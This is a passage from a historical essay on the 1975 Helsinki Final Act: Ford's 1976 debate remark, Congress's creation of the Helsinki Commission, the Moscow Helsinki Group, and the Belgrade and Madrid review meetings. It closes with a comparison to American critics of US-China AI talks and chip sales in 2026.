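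The History News Network article suggests that Ford misremembered his lines and said "there is none" about Soviet domination when the words were meant for the doctrine. This is plausible but hard to prove. Ford gave a different explanation in a 2003 interview with the article's author, saying he had sensed on his 1975 trip that the Poles would never accept Soviet domination "over the long haul". His second answer in the debate supports his version, since he probably would not have gone on to name Poland if he had merely misspoken.

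Ford's mistake in the debate with Carter grew out of the earlier controversy over Helsinki. For fourteen months people had accused him of accepting Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and he had learned to deny the charge with some heat. In Milwaukee he correctly said that the United States did not accept this domination, but in San Francisco he denied that it existed.

Ford then took too long to correct himself. Six days passed after the debate before he plainly told a group of ethnic leaders, on 12 October, that he had made a mistake and had not expressed himself clearly. His press office reissued his earlier statements on Eastern Europe the same day.

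### What it cost him

Ford lost on 2 November by two percentage points. Snyder concludes that the White House's mishandling of the Helsinki controversy contributed to his defeat, but gives no polling or voting figures to support this. Kline accepts that the defeat had many causes, but calls the accords' role "critical" and judges Ford's debate answer the most damaging part. Neither estimates how many votes the agreement itself lost him, and there may be no good way to find out.

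The effect of Ford's debate remark about Eastern Europe is easier to measure because pollsters interviewed viewers that night. In the first hours after the debate, the Ford campaign's pollsters found that more viewers thought Ford had won than Carter. By the following evening, after a day of news reports about the remark, Carter led on the same question by roughly three to one. Most viewers had evidently missed the mistake or thought it unimportant until they saw the news coverage.

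Far fewer people changed their vote than changed their opinion of the debate. The table gives approximate Gallup figures and the main explanations for the result.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon pardon, September 1974 | Approval fell from 66 to 50 per cent within the month, and most people still disapproved of the pardon in 1976 | Large and lasting |
| Economy | Unemployment was close to 8 per cent on election day, and about three-quarters of people named prices or jobs as the main national problem | Large |
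| Signing the Final Act | Approval fell from 52 to 45 per cent over the summer of 1975, with several causes | Small among voters in general, greater among conservatives and some ethnic groups |
| Debate remark | Carter's lead grew from about 2 points to about 6 | A few points, mostly temporary |

Ford recovered from the debate enough to lead by one point in Gallup's last survey, at the end of October. But his remark had stopped his advance for a week or more when he had little time left, and it kept him talking about Poland when he wanted to talk about Carter's inexperience.

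The result was so close that any of several causes could have decided it. Ford would have stayed in office if about 23,000 people in Ohio and Wisconsin had voted for him instead of Carter, and both states had large Polish, Slovak and other Eastern European communities. The debate remark, or even the Final Act, could have shifted that many votes, but so could the pardon, a factory closure in Cleveland or the weather. Ford also carried Illinois, Michigan and New Jersey, where Eastern European Americans were at least as numerous. Many Eastern European American voters were Catholics from Democratic families, and it would have been normal in any year for most of the group to vote for a moderate Democrat like Carter.

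After the election, Reagan blamed Ford's defeat partly on the Democratic Congress, for allegedly holding back campaign funds, and on the Watergate film *All the President's Men*, according to a book excerpt on LibraryAware. Warner Bros. had put the film back into six hundred cinemas two weeks before the vote. Reagan had an obvious reason not to dwell on the damage his own campaign had done to Ford.

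The Final Act probably hurt Ford most in the primaries, where the voters who cared about it were concentrated. It helped Reagan argue that a Republican president had gone soft on communism, and Reagan came within 60 delegates of a majority at the convention. After eight months of fighting for the nomination, Ford started the general election with less money, fewer enthusiastic supporters and a platform he did not want. The Panama Canal, Kissinger and Reagan's own talent contributed more to that fight than the Final Act did. In the autumn, the agreement mattered chiefly because Frankel asked Ford about it in a debate.

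Kline points out that Ford did not mention the Helsinki accords among his achievements in his last State of the Union address in January 1977. Years later he called Helsinki "my finest hour".

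## How Congress created the Helsinki Commission

Millicent Fenwick, a first-term Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, went to the Soviet Union in August 1975, shortly after Ford signed the Final Act. She was the most junior of nineteen representatives travelling with Carl Albert, the Speaker of the House. Like many people in Congress, she feared that the agreement had conceded too much to Moscow. She came home wanting a commission to check whether the Soviet government kept its commitments, and Congress created one ten months later.

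### Fenwick's visit to Moscow

*A Dialogue on Human Rights* (Finch, 2012) describes how Fenwick found the dissidents. At an embassy reception she asked Christopher Wren of the New York Times about them, and the next day he drove her to the flat of Valentin Turchin, who led the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. There the physicist Yuri Orlov suggested that Soviet human rights campaigners and American politicians could use basket three as a basis for working together. He also gave her an appeal to Congress with fifteen demands about political prisoners, including an end to forced labour camps and to restrictions on mail.

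Other people came to see her at night in her hotels in Moscow and Leningrad. When she asked how they dared, they said it was their only hope, because the KGB, the Soviet secret police, now knew she had seen them. On her last day she asked Brezhnev to look into individual cases, and he later called her "obsessed".

Her visitors believed that the police would be more careful with people whom Americans knew by name. The State Department had long assumed that public pressure would do little good and might make things worse. In 1962, one of its officials had written that it was very difficult for Washington to help minorities in territory fully controlled by a foreign government. But several members of Congress who visited that summer sided with the dissidents. Joshua Eilberg, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said that everything Congress did, including its restrictions on trade, helped people trying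 to leave.

### The Case-Fenwick bill

Fenwick introduced her bill on 9 September 1975. Clifford Case, a Republican senator from her state, introduced it in the Senate on 17 November, just after Moscow had refused to let Sakharov collect his Nobel Prize in Oslo. The White House file on the bill, *S. 2679* (1976), reprints his speech. Case admitted that monitoring would not necessarily make Moscow comply, but he thought it would show how far Moscow was complying and draw international attention to the results. He wanted Congress to do the monitoring because the executive branch too often seemed to treat human rights as a secondary concern.

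Both sides of the 1975 dispute could support the bill without agreeing on whether Ford had been right to go to Helsinki. It could appeal to members who expected Moscow to cheat and wanted the violations recorded, as well as to those who thought the human rights language was useful and wanted someone to use it.

Eventually 96 representatives sponsored the bill or an identical one, slightly more than had put their names to the Baltic resolutions. Many of the organisations that had campaigned in 1975 for a Baltic disclaimer or for freer emigration now supported monitoring. On 4 May 1976 Dante Fascell's subcommittee heard from Edward Sumanas of the Joint Baltic American Committee, which a year earlier had only been able to send the subcommittee letters. Derwinski and witnesses from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry and the American Hungarian Federation also testified.

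The committee's list of supporters included the Polish American Congress, the Lithuanian American Council, the Czechoslovak National Council of America and the Veterans of Foreign Wars, whose commander had told Ford the previous July that the agreement wrote off Eastern Europe. These groups had wanted different things in 1975, but each could support the bill without withdrawing its objections.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill in April without dissent, and the full Senate passed it on 5 May. The House passed its version later that month by 240 votes to 95, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported.

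The original bill provided for eleven commissioners, with the eight from Congress divided equally between the parties. The House committee raised the number to fifteen and gave the majority party in each chamber four of its six seats. Two Republicans had therefore proposed a body that Democrats would control. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, had already added the task of promoting trade and exchanges and the requirement that the president submit reports. The final law followed the House version:

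- **Members:** Six representatives, six senators and one official each from the State, Defense and Commerce departments. The Speaker appoints the representatives and chooses one of them as chairman, the president of the Senate appoints the senators, and the president of the United States appoints the officials.
- **Tasks:** To monitor how the signatories comply with or violate the Final Act, especially its humanitarian provisions, and to encourage American programmes for trade and exchanges with the East.
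- **Powers:** To summon witnesses and documents by subpoena and to take testimony under oath.
- **Money and staff:** Up to $350,000 a year, and freedom to hire outside the civil service rules.
- **Presidential reports:** A detailed survey of compliance every six months, with a list of American programmes.

The law set no end date for the commission. In the Helsinki Commission's podcast episode *Helsinki on the Hill Episode 1 In the Beginning* (2019), a staff member called the commission "a little bit of an unusual animal", since few American bodies seat legislators and officials together.

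### Why Ford's advisers told him to sign

The State Department had opposed the bill since January. Robert McCloskey, who had signed the department's assurance on the Baltic states in 1975, wrote to both foreign affairs committees that the department was already monitoring compliance. Embassies were reporting on it, and the NATO allies were sharing what they learned. American diplomats had also cited the Final Act when they asked Moscow to let divided families reunite, and in September 1975 the two governments had agreed on multiple-entry visas for American journalists. McCloskey doubted that a commission would add much, and he thought its "extraordinary composition" made it unsuitable for guiding policy.

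The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews bills for the president, agreed that the commission would duplicate existing work. It also disliked requiring the president to report to a body made up mostly of legislators. Above all, it worried that a commission with its own money, staff and subpoena power, and outside the president's effective control, could become "a forum for criticizing the actions of foreign governments".

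The Justice Department examined whether the bill was constitutional. Under the Appointments Clause, the president must generally appoint officers of the United States, but leaders of Congress would choose twelve of the fifteen commissioners. The department concluded that this was acceptable because the commission would only collect information and pass it to Congress, much as a congressional committee does. But the department found it "somewhat anomalous" to monitor a non-binding declaration while ignoring human rights agreements with a firmer legal basis.

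None of these agencies advised a veto. Justice left the decision to the State Department, which cited the bill's overwhelming support in Congress and recommended that Ford sign it or let it become law without his signature. The budget office recommended approval for the same reason and because Justice saw no constitutional problem. The Commerce Department warned that the public might take a veto as "evidence of a callous Administration attitude toward the question of human rights".

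Ford needed to avoid that impression. He signed the bill on 3 June, five days before Republican primaries in California, Ohio and New Jersey, the home state of both sponsors. His adviser on ethnic affairs, Myron Kuropas, had suggested in March that he consider supporting the bill. Friedersdorf, who handled relations with Congress, wanted Case and Fenwick at the signing, and another aide asked for advance notice so that the staff could telephone people with the news.

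Yet Ford signed the bill before a small audience and issued no statement, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Finch suggests the White House did not want to draw attention to its earlier opposition. If so, the caution was probably a mistake, because the bill gave Ford a good answer to critics who accused him of accepting Soviet promises on trust.

### Fascell and Kissinger

The Speaker made Fascell chairman, although Fascell had doubted in May 1975 that the conference's principles would change anything. Pell became co-chairman. The other members included Fenwick, Case and John Buchanan, the Alabama Republican who had pressed Hartman about a Baltic disclaimer.

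Kissinger saw the commission as a congressional intrusion into the executive's conduct of foreign affairs, according to Finch, and many State Department officials refused to take part. The administration was also slow to fill its three seats. GAO's *Helsinki Commission* (1985), an evaluation by Congress's auditing agency, dates the appointments to 12 October 1976, four months after Ford signed the law. On the same day, Ford admitted to ethnic leaders that he had made a mistake in his debate with Carter. The timing may be a coincidence, but by then he badly needed something to offer them.

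The executive commissioners barely took part in the study mission to Europe that November. The officials from Defense and Commerce attended the opening joint session in Brussels and the closing one in London. Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, attended only the Brussels session. The five commissioners who visited governments were all members of Congress. The Warsaw Pact countries refused to receive them, so they learned about the East from diplomats, journalists, businessmen and recent exiles.

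European officials told them that the Final Act had already achieved more than Western governments had expected. Few claimed much progress except on reuniting families, and only with some Eastern countries. But they could now raise subjects that Eastern diplomats had previously refused to discuss, such as newspaper sales and the treatment of minorities. Some said that junior communist officials had advised their superiors that the Final Act ruled out a planned action. The Helsinki Commission's report acknowledged that such restraint was extremely hard to document.

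The mission also heard that, outside NATO's political meetings, American officials rarely told Europeans what they thought should be done next. Yet the Europeans thought only the United States had the political and economic strength to get much more out of basket three. This was awkward for the State Department, which had told Congress in January that its procedures were sufficient. The department may have been collecting the facts, but it evidently did little with them that the allies could see.

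### The Moscow Helsinki Group

On 12 May 1976, three weeks before Ford signed the law, Orlov announced the Public Group to Promote the Observance of the Helsinki Agreements, better known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. Soviet newspapers had printed the entire Final Act because the government was proud of it. Some readers noticed how much its human rights promises differed from their own lives. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, who became a member of the group, had at first read the human rights section and stopped there, because such promises no longer impressed her.

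The Final Act treated respect for human rights as a condition of peace, so Orlov argued that Western governments had a legitimate interest in how Moscow treated its citizens. He thought their silence resembled the appeasement at Munich. Solzhenitsyn made much the same accusation, but Orlov wanted to use the agreement that Solzhenitsyn had called a betrayal.

The group wrote its reports in a deliberately dry style, tied each one to particular provisions of the Final Act, and addressed them to the 35 signatory governments. Members did not vote on the reports, and only those who signed a report were responsible for its contents. This saved time and let people with different politics and religions work together. The reports covered Crimean Tatars, Pentecostals, Jews refused permission to emigrate, and dissidents held in psychiatric hospitals. Members gave copies to Western correspondents at press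 conferences, sometimes weekly, and American-funded radio stations broadcast the news back to Soviet listeners.

Fenwick introduced her bill eight months before the Moscow group existed, but later accounts sometimes get the order wrong. In a House statement published by the Helsinki Commission (2001), Representative Steny Hoyer recalled that Fenwick and her colleagues had seen monitoring groups form in the East and wanted to encourage them. When Orlov, who had met Fenwick in Turchin's flat, learned of her commission, he thought it an incredible coincidence. Their conversation may have influenced both projects, though neither seems to have been modeled on the other.

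In September 1976 Orlov wrote to Fenwick that the group would send its reports directly to the commission. The commission got detailed evidence from a country that refused to admit its members, and the dissidents got an official audience that could translate and publish their reports and question witnesses about them.

The commission did not keep members of the Moscow Helsinki Group out of prison. The KGB searched several members' homes in January 1977 and soon arrested Orlov, Aleksandr Ginzburg and Anatoly (later Natan) Shcharansky. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp followed by exile, and Shcharansky to thirteen years in prison and camps. The commission held hearings on the prosecutions that June and July, without visible effect on the sentences. Ginzburg testified in Washington in May 1979, but he was free because the United States had exchanged two convicted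 Soviet spies for him and four other prisoners. By 1982 the authorities had left so few members free that the group disbanded.

Critics told GAO that foreign attention made the dissidents' situation worse. Soviet and Eastern European activists who testified to the commission unanimously disagreed and said that the Helsinki process had made their lives easier. Their testimony is some evidence against the critics' claim, but they were not a fair sample, since most had managed to leave, while dissidents such as Orlov, who was then in Siberia, had not.

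### The Belgrade meeting

The study mission had recommended that the commission seek to take part in the 1977 review meeting. Carter's election made this much easier. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed to include commission staff in the American delegation. In March he wrote to Fascell that the staff would have to follow the secretary's instructions when meeting foreign officials.

The commission provided three of the seven American delegates to the preparatory meeting in Belgrade that summer. Eight commissioners and fourteen staff took part in the main meeting, which ran from October 1977 to March 1978. They drafted and delivered speeches, advised on strategy, cabled reports to Washington and led the American side in two working groups. One senior State Department official complained to GAO that the staff had acted too independently in this early period.

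European governments wanted a record of Eastern violations but feared that too many accusations would drive Moscow out of the process. The Americans, led by former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg, were more willing to name individual victims. Soviet delegates called this interference and replied by criticizing American racism and poverty. The concluding document did not mention human rights, but it committed all 35 governments to meet again in Madrid in 1980. This kept the review process going, which was the only aim all the Western governments shared.

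The Soviet criticism led the commission to hold hearings in April 1979 on American compliance and to publish a report covering prison conditions, police misconduct, voting rights and the treatment of women and minorities. The report found the American record very good overall but listed areas that needed improvement. Although the verdict was friendly, the report made it harder to accuse the commission of applying the Final Act only to other countries.

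### Its influence on American policy

Spencer Oliver, the commission's first staff director, made the largest claims for it. In an interview with the Helsinki Commission (2017), he recalled a private meeting with Carter's foreign policy team in the autumn of 1976, where Fascell argued that Carter should make human rights part of his programme. By his account, Senator Hubert Humphrey slammed his hand on the table and said, "By golly, Dante's right!"

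Oliver said that Fascell and his staff later gave Vance four recommendations:

- Turn the State Department's small humanitarian affairs office into a full bureau.
- Put Patricia Derian, a civil rights activist from Mississippi, in charge of it.
- Make her the department's representative on the commission.
- Include the commission in planning for Belgrade.

Vance accepted all four. Derian joined the commission in June 1977, and the Belgrade delegation shows that he carried out the last recommendation too.

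Oliver's account supports the claim that the commission influenced how Carter organised his human rights policy, but it is weaker evidence that the commission gave him the idea. Congress had been attaching human rights conditions to foreign aid and trade for several years, and Carter's campaign had sent an adviser, Eleanor Holmes Norton, to Moscow to meet Sakharov. Carter also had a political reason to take up human rights, because Ford was vulnerable on the subject.

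According to the Helsinki Commission, the former Soviet prisoner Vladimir Bukovsky testified at one of the first hearings on human rights, with Fascell presiding. Carter received Bukovsky at the White House on 1 March 1977, whereas less than two years earlier Ford's staff had been inventing scheduling problems to keep Solzhenitsyn out.

Surviving letters provide better evidence from the preparations for Madrid. In September 1979 Fascell and Pell urged Vance to tell the allies that the review of compliance would be the most important part of the meeting and that the United States would raise specific names and cases. The State Department instructed the delegation accordingly. GAO found that executive officials generally acknowledged the commission's influence and attributed it to the commission's expertise, its links to Congress and its staff's positions on delegations.

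The commission also defended the nonrecognition policy that Baltic Americans had feared losing. When a State Department publication seemed to cast doubt on the policy, the commission objected, apparently with some success. But in 1979 it failed to persuade the administration to take up emigration cases that involved no direct American interest.

GAO's evaluation was not entirely independent. Fascell had asked for it, and GAO processed the commission's payroll and bills. Many of the people GAO consulted had worked with the commission or received its publications. Still, in the case of the instructions for Madrid, the commission asked for a change of approach and got it.

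The commission's effect on Soviet conduct is harder to show. By 1984 it had about 3,500 active cases, more than 700 of them involving political prisoners. Its staff estimated that they had helped resolve another 1,800, but most of those involved Romania. State Department officials thought Romania cooperated partly to avoid losing its normal tariff treatment under the Jackson-Vanik amendment. The amendment's trade penalty may therefore have helped these families more than the Helsinki Final Act did.

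The number of people allowed to leave the Soviet Union more than tripled between 1975 and 1979, but by 1983 it had fallen to less than 5 per cent of the 1979 figure. The commission pressed its cases throughout, so the state of relations between Washington and Moscow probably affected emigration more than the commission's work did.

### Duplication and grandstanding

McCloskey was partly right to object that the commission would duplicate existing work. The commission and the State Department both kept lists of families who wanted to be reunited, and the commission drew heavily on the department's embassy cables for its own reports. The department also wrote the president's semiannual reports to the commission. A later version of the law, in *Public law establishing commission*, replaced those reports with an annual one from the secretary of state.

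The State Department's list consisted mainly of relatives of American citizens, while the commission's also included relatives of permanent residents and people who wanted to go to other countries. The commission also collected and published testimony from exiles and underground documents from dissidents. The State Department could have done all this, but it had other business with Moscow, and under Kissinger it had shown little wish to embarrass the Soviet government in public. By 1985, State Department officials considered the commission's casework a supplement to their own.

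The budget office had correctly predicted that the commission would become a forum for criticising foreign governments. Fenwick and Case would not have seen this as a reason to oppose it, because publicity was the only penalty available for breaking a political commitment, and the commission could provide it.

Whether this was grandstanding depends partly on the quality of the work. Seven of the eleven professional staff had advanced degrees, eight could work in Russian, and most stayed for years. Scholars whom GAO consulted generally found the publications balanced and useful. The commission's foreign travel was expensive, at $154,648 in 1980, the fifth-highest total among House committees and similar groups. But 71 per cent of that went on the Madrid conference, where its staff did work that the State Department would otherwise have paid its own people to do.

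The complaint of one-sidedness is more persuasive. The commission had hardly examined NATO members other than the United States, or neutral countries, apart from a 1982 report on Turkey and some items on Yugoslavia. One private organisation told the auditors that it was disappointed by this. The commission also neglected Pell's second task of promoting trade and exchanges. Its staff blamed the hostile climate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the commission had concentrated on human rights from the start.

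The constitutional problem proved more serious than the Justice Department had expected. The department had approved the commission because it would only gather information, but within a year the commission's staff were speaking for the United States at international meetings. They reported to members of Congress, who are not supposed to conduct diplomacy. Vance's letter eased the problem by placing the staff under his instructions. Nobody the auditors consulted wanted to change the arrangement, but State Department officials did not want Congress to repeat it elsewhere.

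No other signatory had created such a body by 1985, and Cardin (2016) said in *40th Anniversary of the U.S. Helsinki Commission* that this was still true.

### Former opponents and the Final Act

Some critics changed their minds quickly. Andrei Sinyavsky, a writer whom a Soviet court had sent to a labour camp for publishing abroad, told the study mission in Paris that he wept when he first read the Final Act because he thought the West was again abandoning the people of the communist countries. After rereading it, he decided it could help expand their freedom, but only if Western governments insisted on it. Other former critics told the mission that they would have been less hostile in 1975 if they had known more about the text.

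American opponents more often changed how they used the agreement than what they thought of Ford's trip. Baltic organisations had feared that Moscow would cite the Final Act against them, but now the commission, a government body, was citing it against Moscow. In 1981 the Joint Baltic American National Committee gave the commission an award, which it could do while still believing that Ford should have insisted on a disclaimer.

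Reagan changed course most visibly. He had attacked the Final Act in the 1976 primaries, and as late as the summer of 1980 he questioned whether American diplomats should go to the Madrid meeting when Carter was keeping American athletes away from the Moscow Olympics. But the meeting was already under way when he became president in January 1981, and he kept the United States in it. He also kept Max Kampelman, a Democrat whom Carter had appointed to the delegation, and Kampelman led it until the meeting ended in September 1983.

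The commission remained central to the delegation. Fascell and his Senate co-chairman served as the delegation's vice-chairmen, and Oliver as its deputy chairman. Representatives of private human rights organisations joined as public members. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Western ministers used the meeting to condemn it. The talks then stalled, and the delegates adjourned for eight months.

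When the delegates finally agreed on a concluding document in 1983, Reagan endorsed it. He said he had no illusions about the Soviet system, but that the Helsinki and Madrid agreements set out "a clearer code of conduct for all 35 CSCE states". Ford had defended the Final Act to the ethnic leaders in almost the same way.

Reagan's position had changed less than this suggests. He still distrusted Soviet promises, but withdrawing from the process in 1983 would not have undone Brezhnev's summit, and the United States would have lost a place to accuse Moscow in front of its own allies. Two of Reagan's appointees to the commission, Richard Perle and Elliott Abrams, had worked for Senator Jackson, and Perle had helped write the Jackson-Vanik amendment. Joining a body that recorded Soviet violations did not require them to conclude that Jackson had been wrong in 1975.

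Historians still disagree about how much the Helsinki process helped end the Cold War. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, note that many give it credit but some dissent. Bloed (2023), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, assumes that the CSCE played some part. In 2001, Hoyer described the commission as one cog among many, "maybe with some extra grease".

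Ford also later spoke well of the commission his administration had opposed. In August 2001 he told Fenwick's biographer, Amy Schapiro, that once he had signed the Final Act he felt it was "absolutely essential to proceed with the review process". He said that anyone who wanted to implement the agreement had to monitor it.

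## American opposition to AI agreements with China

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI, to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in nuclear and other major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems become. Like the Final Act, the agreements are political commitments, and the Senate has not voted on them.

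Critics of China in Congress have fought much harder over computer chips than over the talks, which have so far required very few concessions from the United States. Their arguments about chips are still the best guide to how they would respond to an agreement that required more.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the conversation drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The official list of participants,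 however, includes China's science and information technology ministries, so the problem may have been who those ministries sent.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to verify this. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the outcomes of the talks up to then as modest.

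The dialogue revived under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to government talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced the talks, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

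Officials held the first round shortly before Xi came to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. After the summit on 24 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

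The two governments described the dialogue in different words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese State Council then announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in a text that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one. The difference hardly matters for a series of meetings but would matter in an agreement that limited a particular kind of system.

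Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small engagement would break the first rule but perhaps not the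 second. A week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also disagreed about AI regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

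### Theft and bad faith

In 1975 critics said that Moscow would not keep its word. Today's critics say much the same about Beijing, but they usually start by accusing it of stealing technology. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026, witnesses including David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that decades of stolen technology had strengthened China and that its spies were now after AI. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other speakers cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

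The White House's science office made a similar accusation in a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", alleging that foreign actors, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as part of the domestic pressure on Trump to tighten controls.

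A scandal at Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made the subject harder to avoid. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen summit over spying allegations involving a Chinese national he had been in a relationship with. On the eve of the meeting, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quoted a prediction that "this scandal will be in the room." Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had not discussed it.

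John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, questioned Huang on 1 December. Afterwards he called Huang "very naive about the challenge we face from China" and said he had found it hard to believe that Huang was unaware of the threat of espionage (Select Committee, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Evidence of theft is a good reason to protect secrets, and it bears on whether Beijing would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage. It is less relevant to the commitments made so far. Neither side gains much by cheating on a warning channel, although either could fail to use it. Concern about cheating applies more to the promise about military decisions, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program ordered a strike.

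### Keeping the American lead

Members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead in AI. At a congressional hearing on 11 June 2026, they agreed that the next AI breakthrough had to be American, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two weeks later Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned that China was eroding the American advantage.

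Trump is the most powerful person to hold this view. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Ford defended the Helsinki Final Act against critics who thought it gave too much away, but Trump is negotiating with Xi while making part of the critics' case himself. This probably protects the talks from attacks from the right, but it also makes them less likely to produce anything demanding.

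Bessent combines the two positions more carefully. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

People who want a mutual slowdown disagree with these critics about how it would affect the American lead over China. The United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped at the same time and could prove it, but the gap would close if China could keep copying models that American companies had already released or train new ones in secret. The accusations about distillation therefore matter more for a slowdown than for the warning channel.

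Chinese officials are similarly suspicious of the United States. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each government sees the other as the main obstacle.

### Repression and legitimacy

Some opponents worry less about a Chinese lead than about what the Communist Party does with AI at home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it made no sense to sell Beijing the tools for an "AI totalitarian state".

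Some evidence supports the worry. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked for help with a surveillance tool. The users said the tool was meant to find social media posts about protests in Western countries and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it.

This argument is strong against selling chips to the police but weak against a warning channel. Exchanging methods for testing and controlling models is a harder case, because a technique that makes a model obey its developer more reliably can prevent accidents but can also help a developer make the model censor.

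The complaint that a summit honours a dictatorship is weaker than it was in 1975. The United States has had full diplomatic relations with Beijing since 1979 and trades heavily with it, so one more meeting changes little. Xi still gains some prestige. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the summit as Xi's opportunity to show that he could sustain engagement with Washington while hosting a large regional gathering. Trump called him "my friend". The Chinese announcement in May also referred to the two countries as "leading AI powers", a description that legislators who think China gained that position by theft would probably dislike.

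Taiwan is the issue most likely to revive the old fear of a sell-out. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the difficult questions the September meeting left unresolved. If Trump softened American language on Taiwan at a summit that also produced an AI agreement, critics would probably attack the two together.

In Britain, Liz Truss raised the objection in 2023, after Rishi Sunak, her successor as prime minister, invited China to his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. She asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak refused, and China signed the summit's declaration along with the United States and the European Union. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States did not.

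### Who profits from selling chips

Many critics suspect that companies want good relations with China so that they can sell their products there, and they usually cite Nvidia. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

Huang had long argued that if American companies stayed out of China, Chinese developers would build on Chinese chips and the United States would lose its influence over them. He said in November 2025 that China was only "nanoseconds behind America". His argument has some merit, but Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars if the government accepted it.

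On 2 December 2026 the House Select Committee on China published Moolenaar's account of an interview with Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to Moolenaar, Teter revealed that Nvidia had secretly agreed with Beijing not to move critical technology to the United States, as a condition for buying the networking company Mellanox. Moolenaar also accused him of "alarming cluelessness" about espionage. Moolenaar was a hostile questioner, but if he is right about Mellanox, the agreement supports the suspicion that Beijing can make an American company's access to the Chinese market depend on political favours.

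Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. So far, allowing the sales has neither given China the large numbers of these chips that opponents feared nor kept it dependent on American chips, as supporters hoped.

Anthropic supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would also handicap its Chinese competitors. AI companies can therefore have a commercial interest in either allowing or restricting these sales. The suspicion about motives applies more clearly to chip sales than to safety talks, because nobody makes much money from the talks.

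### The case for talking

Seventeen Democratic senators, including Maria Cantwell of Washington, asked for much more than Trump was prepared to discuss. Just before the September summit, they asked him to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they proposed common testing rules and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

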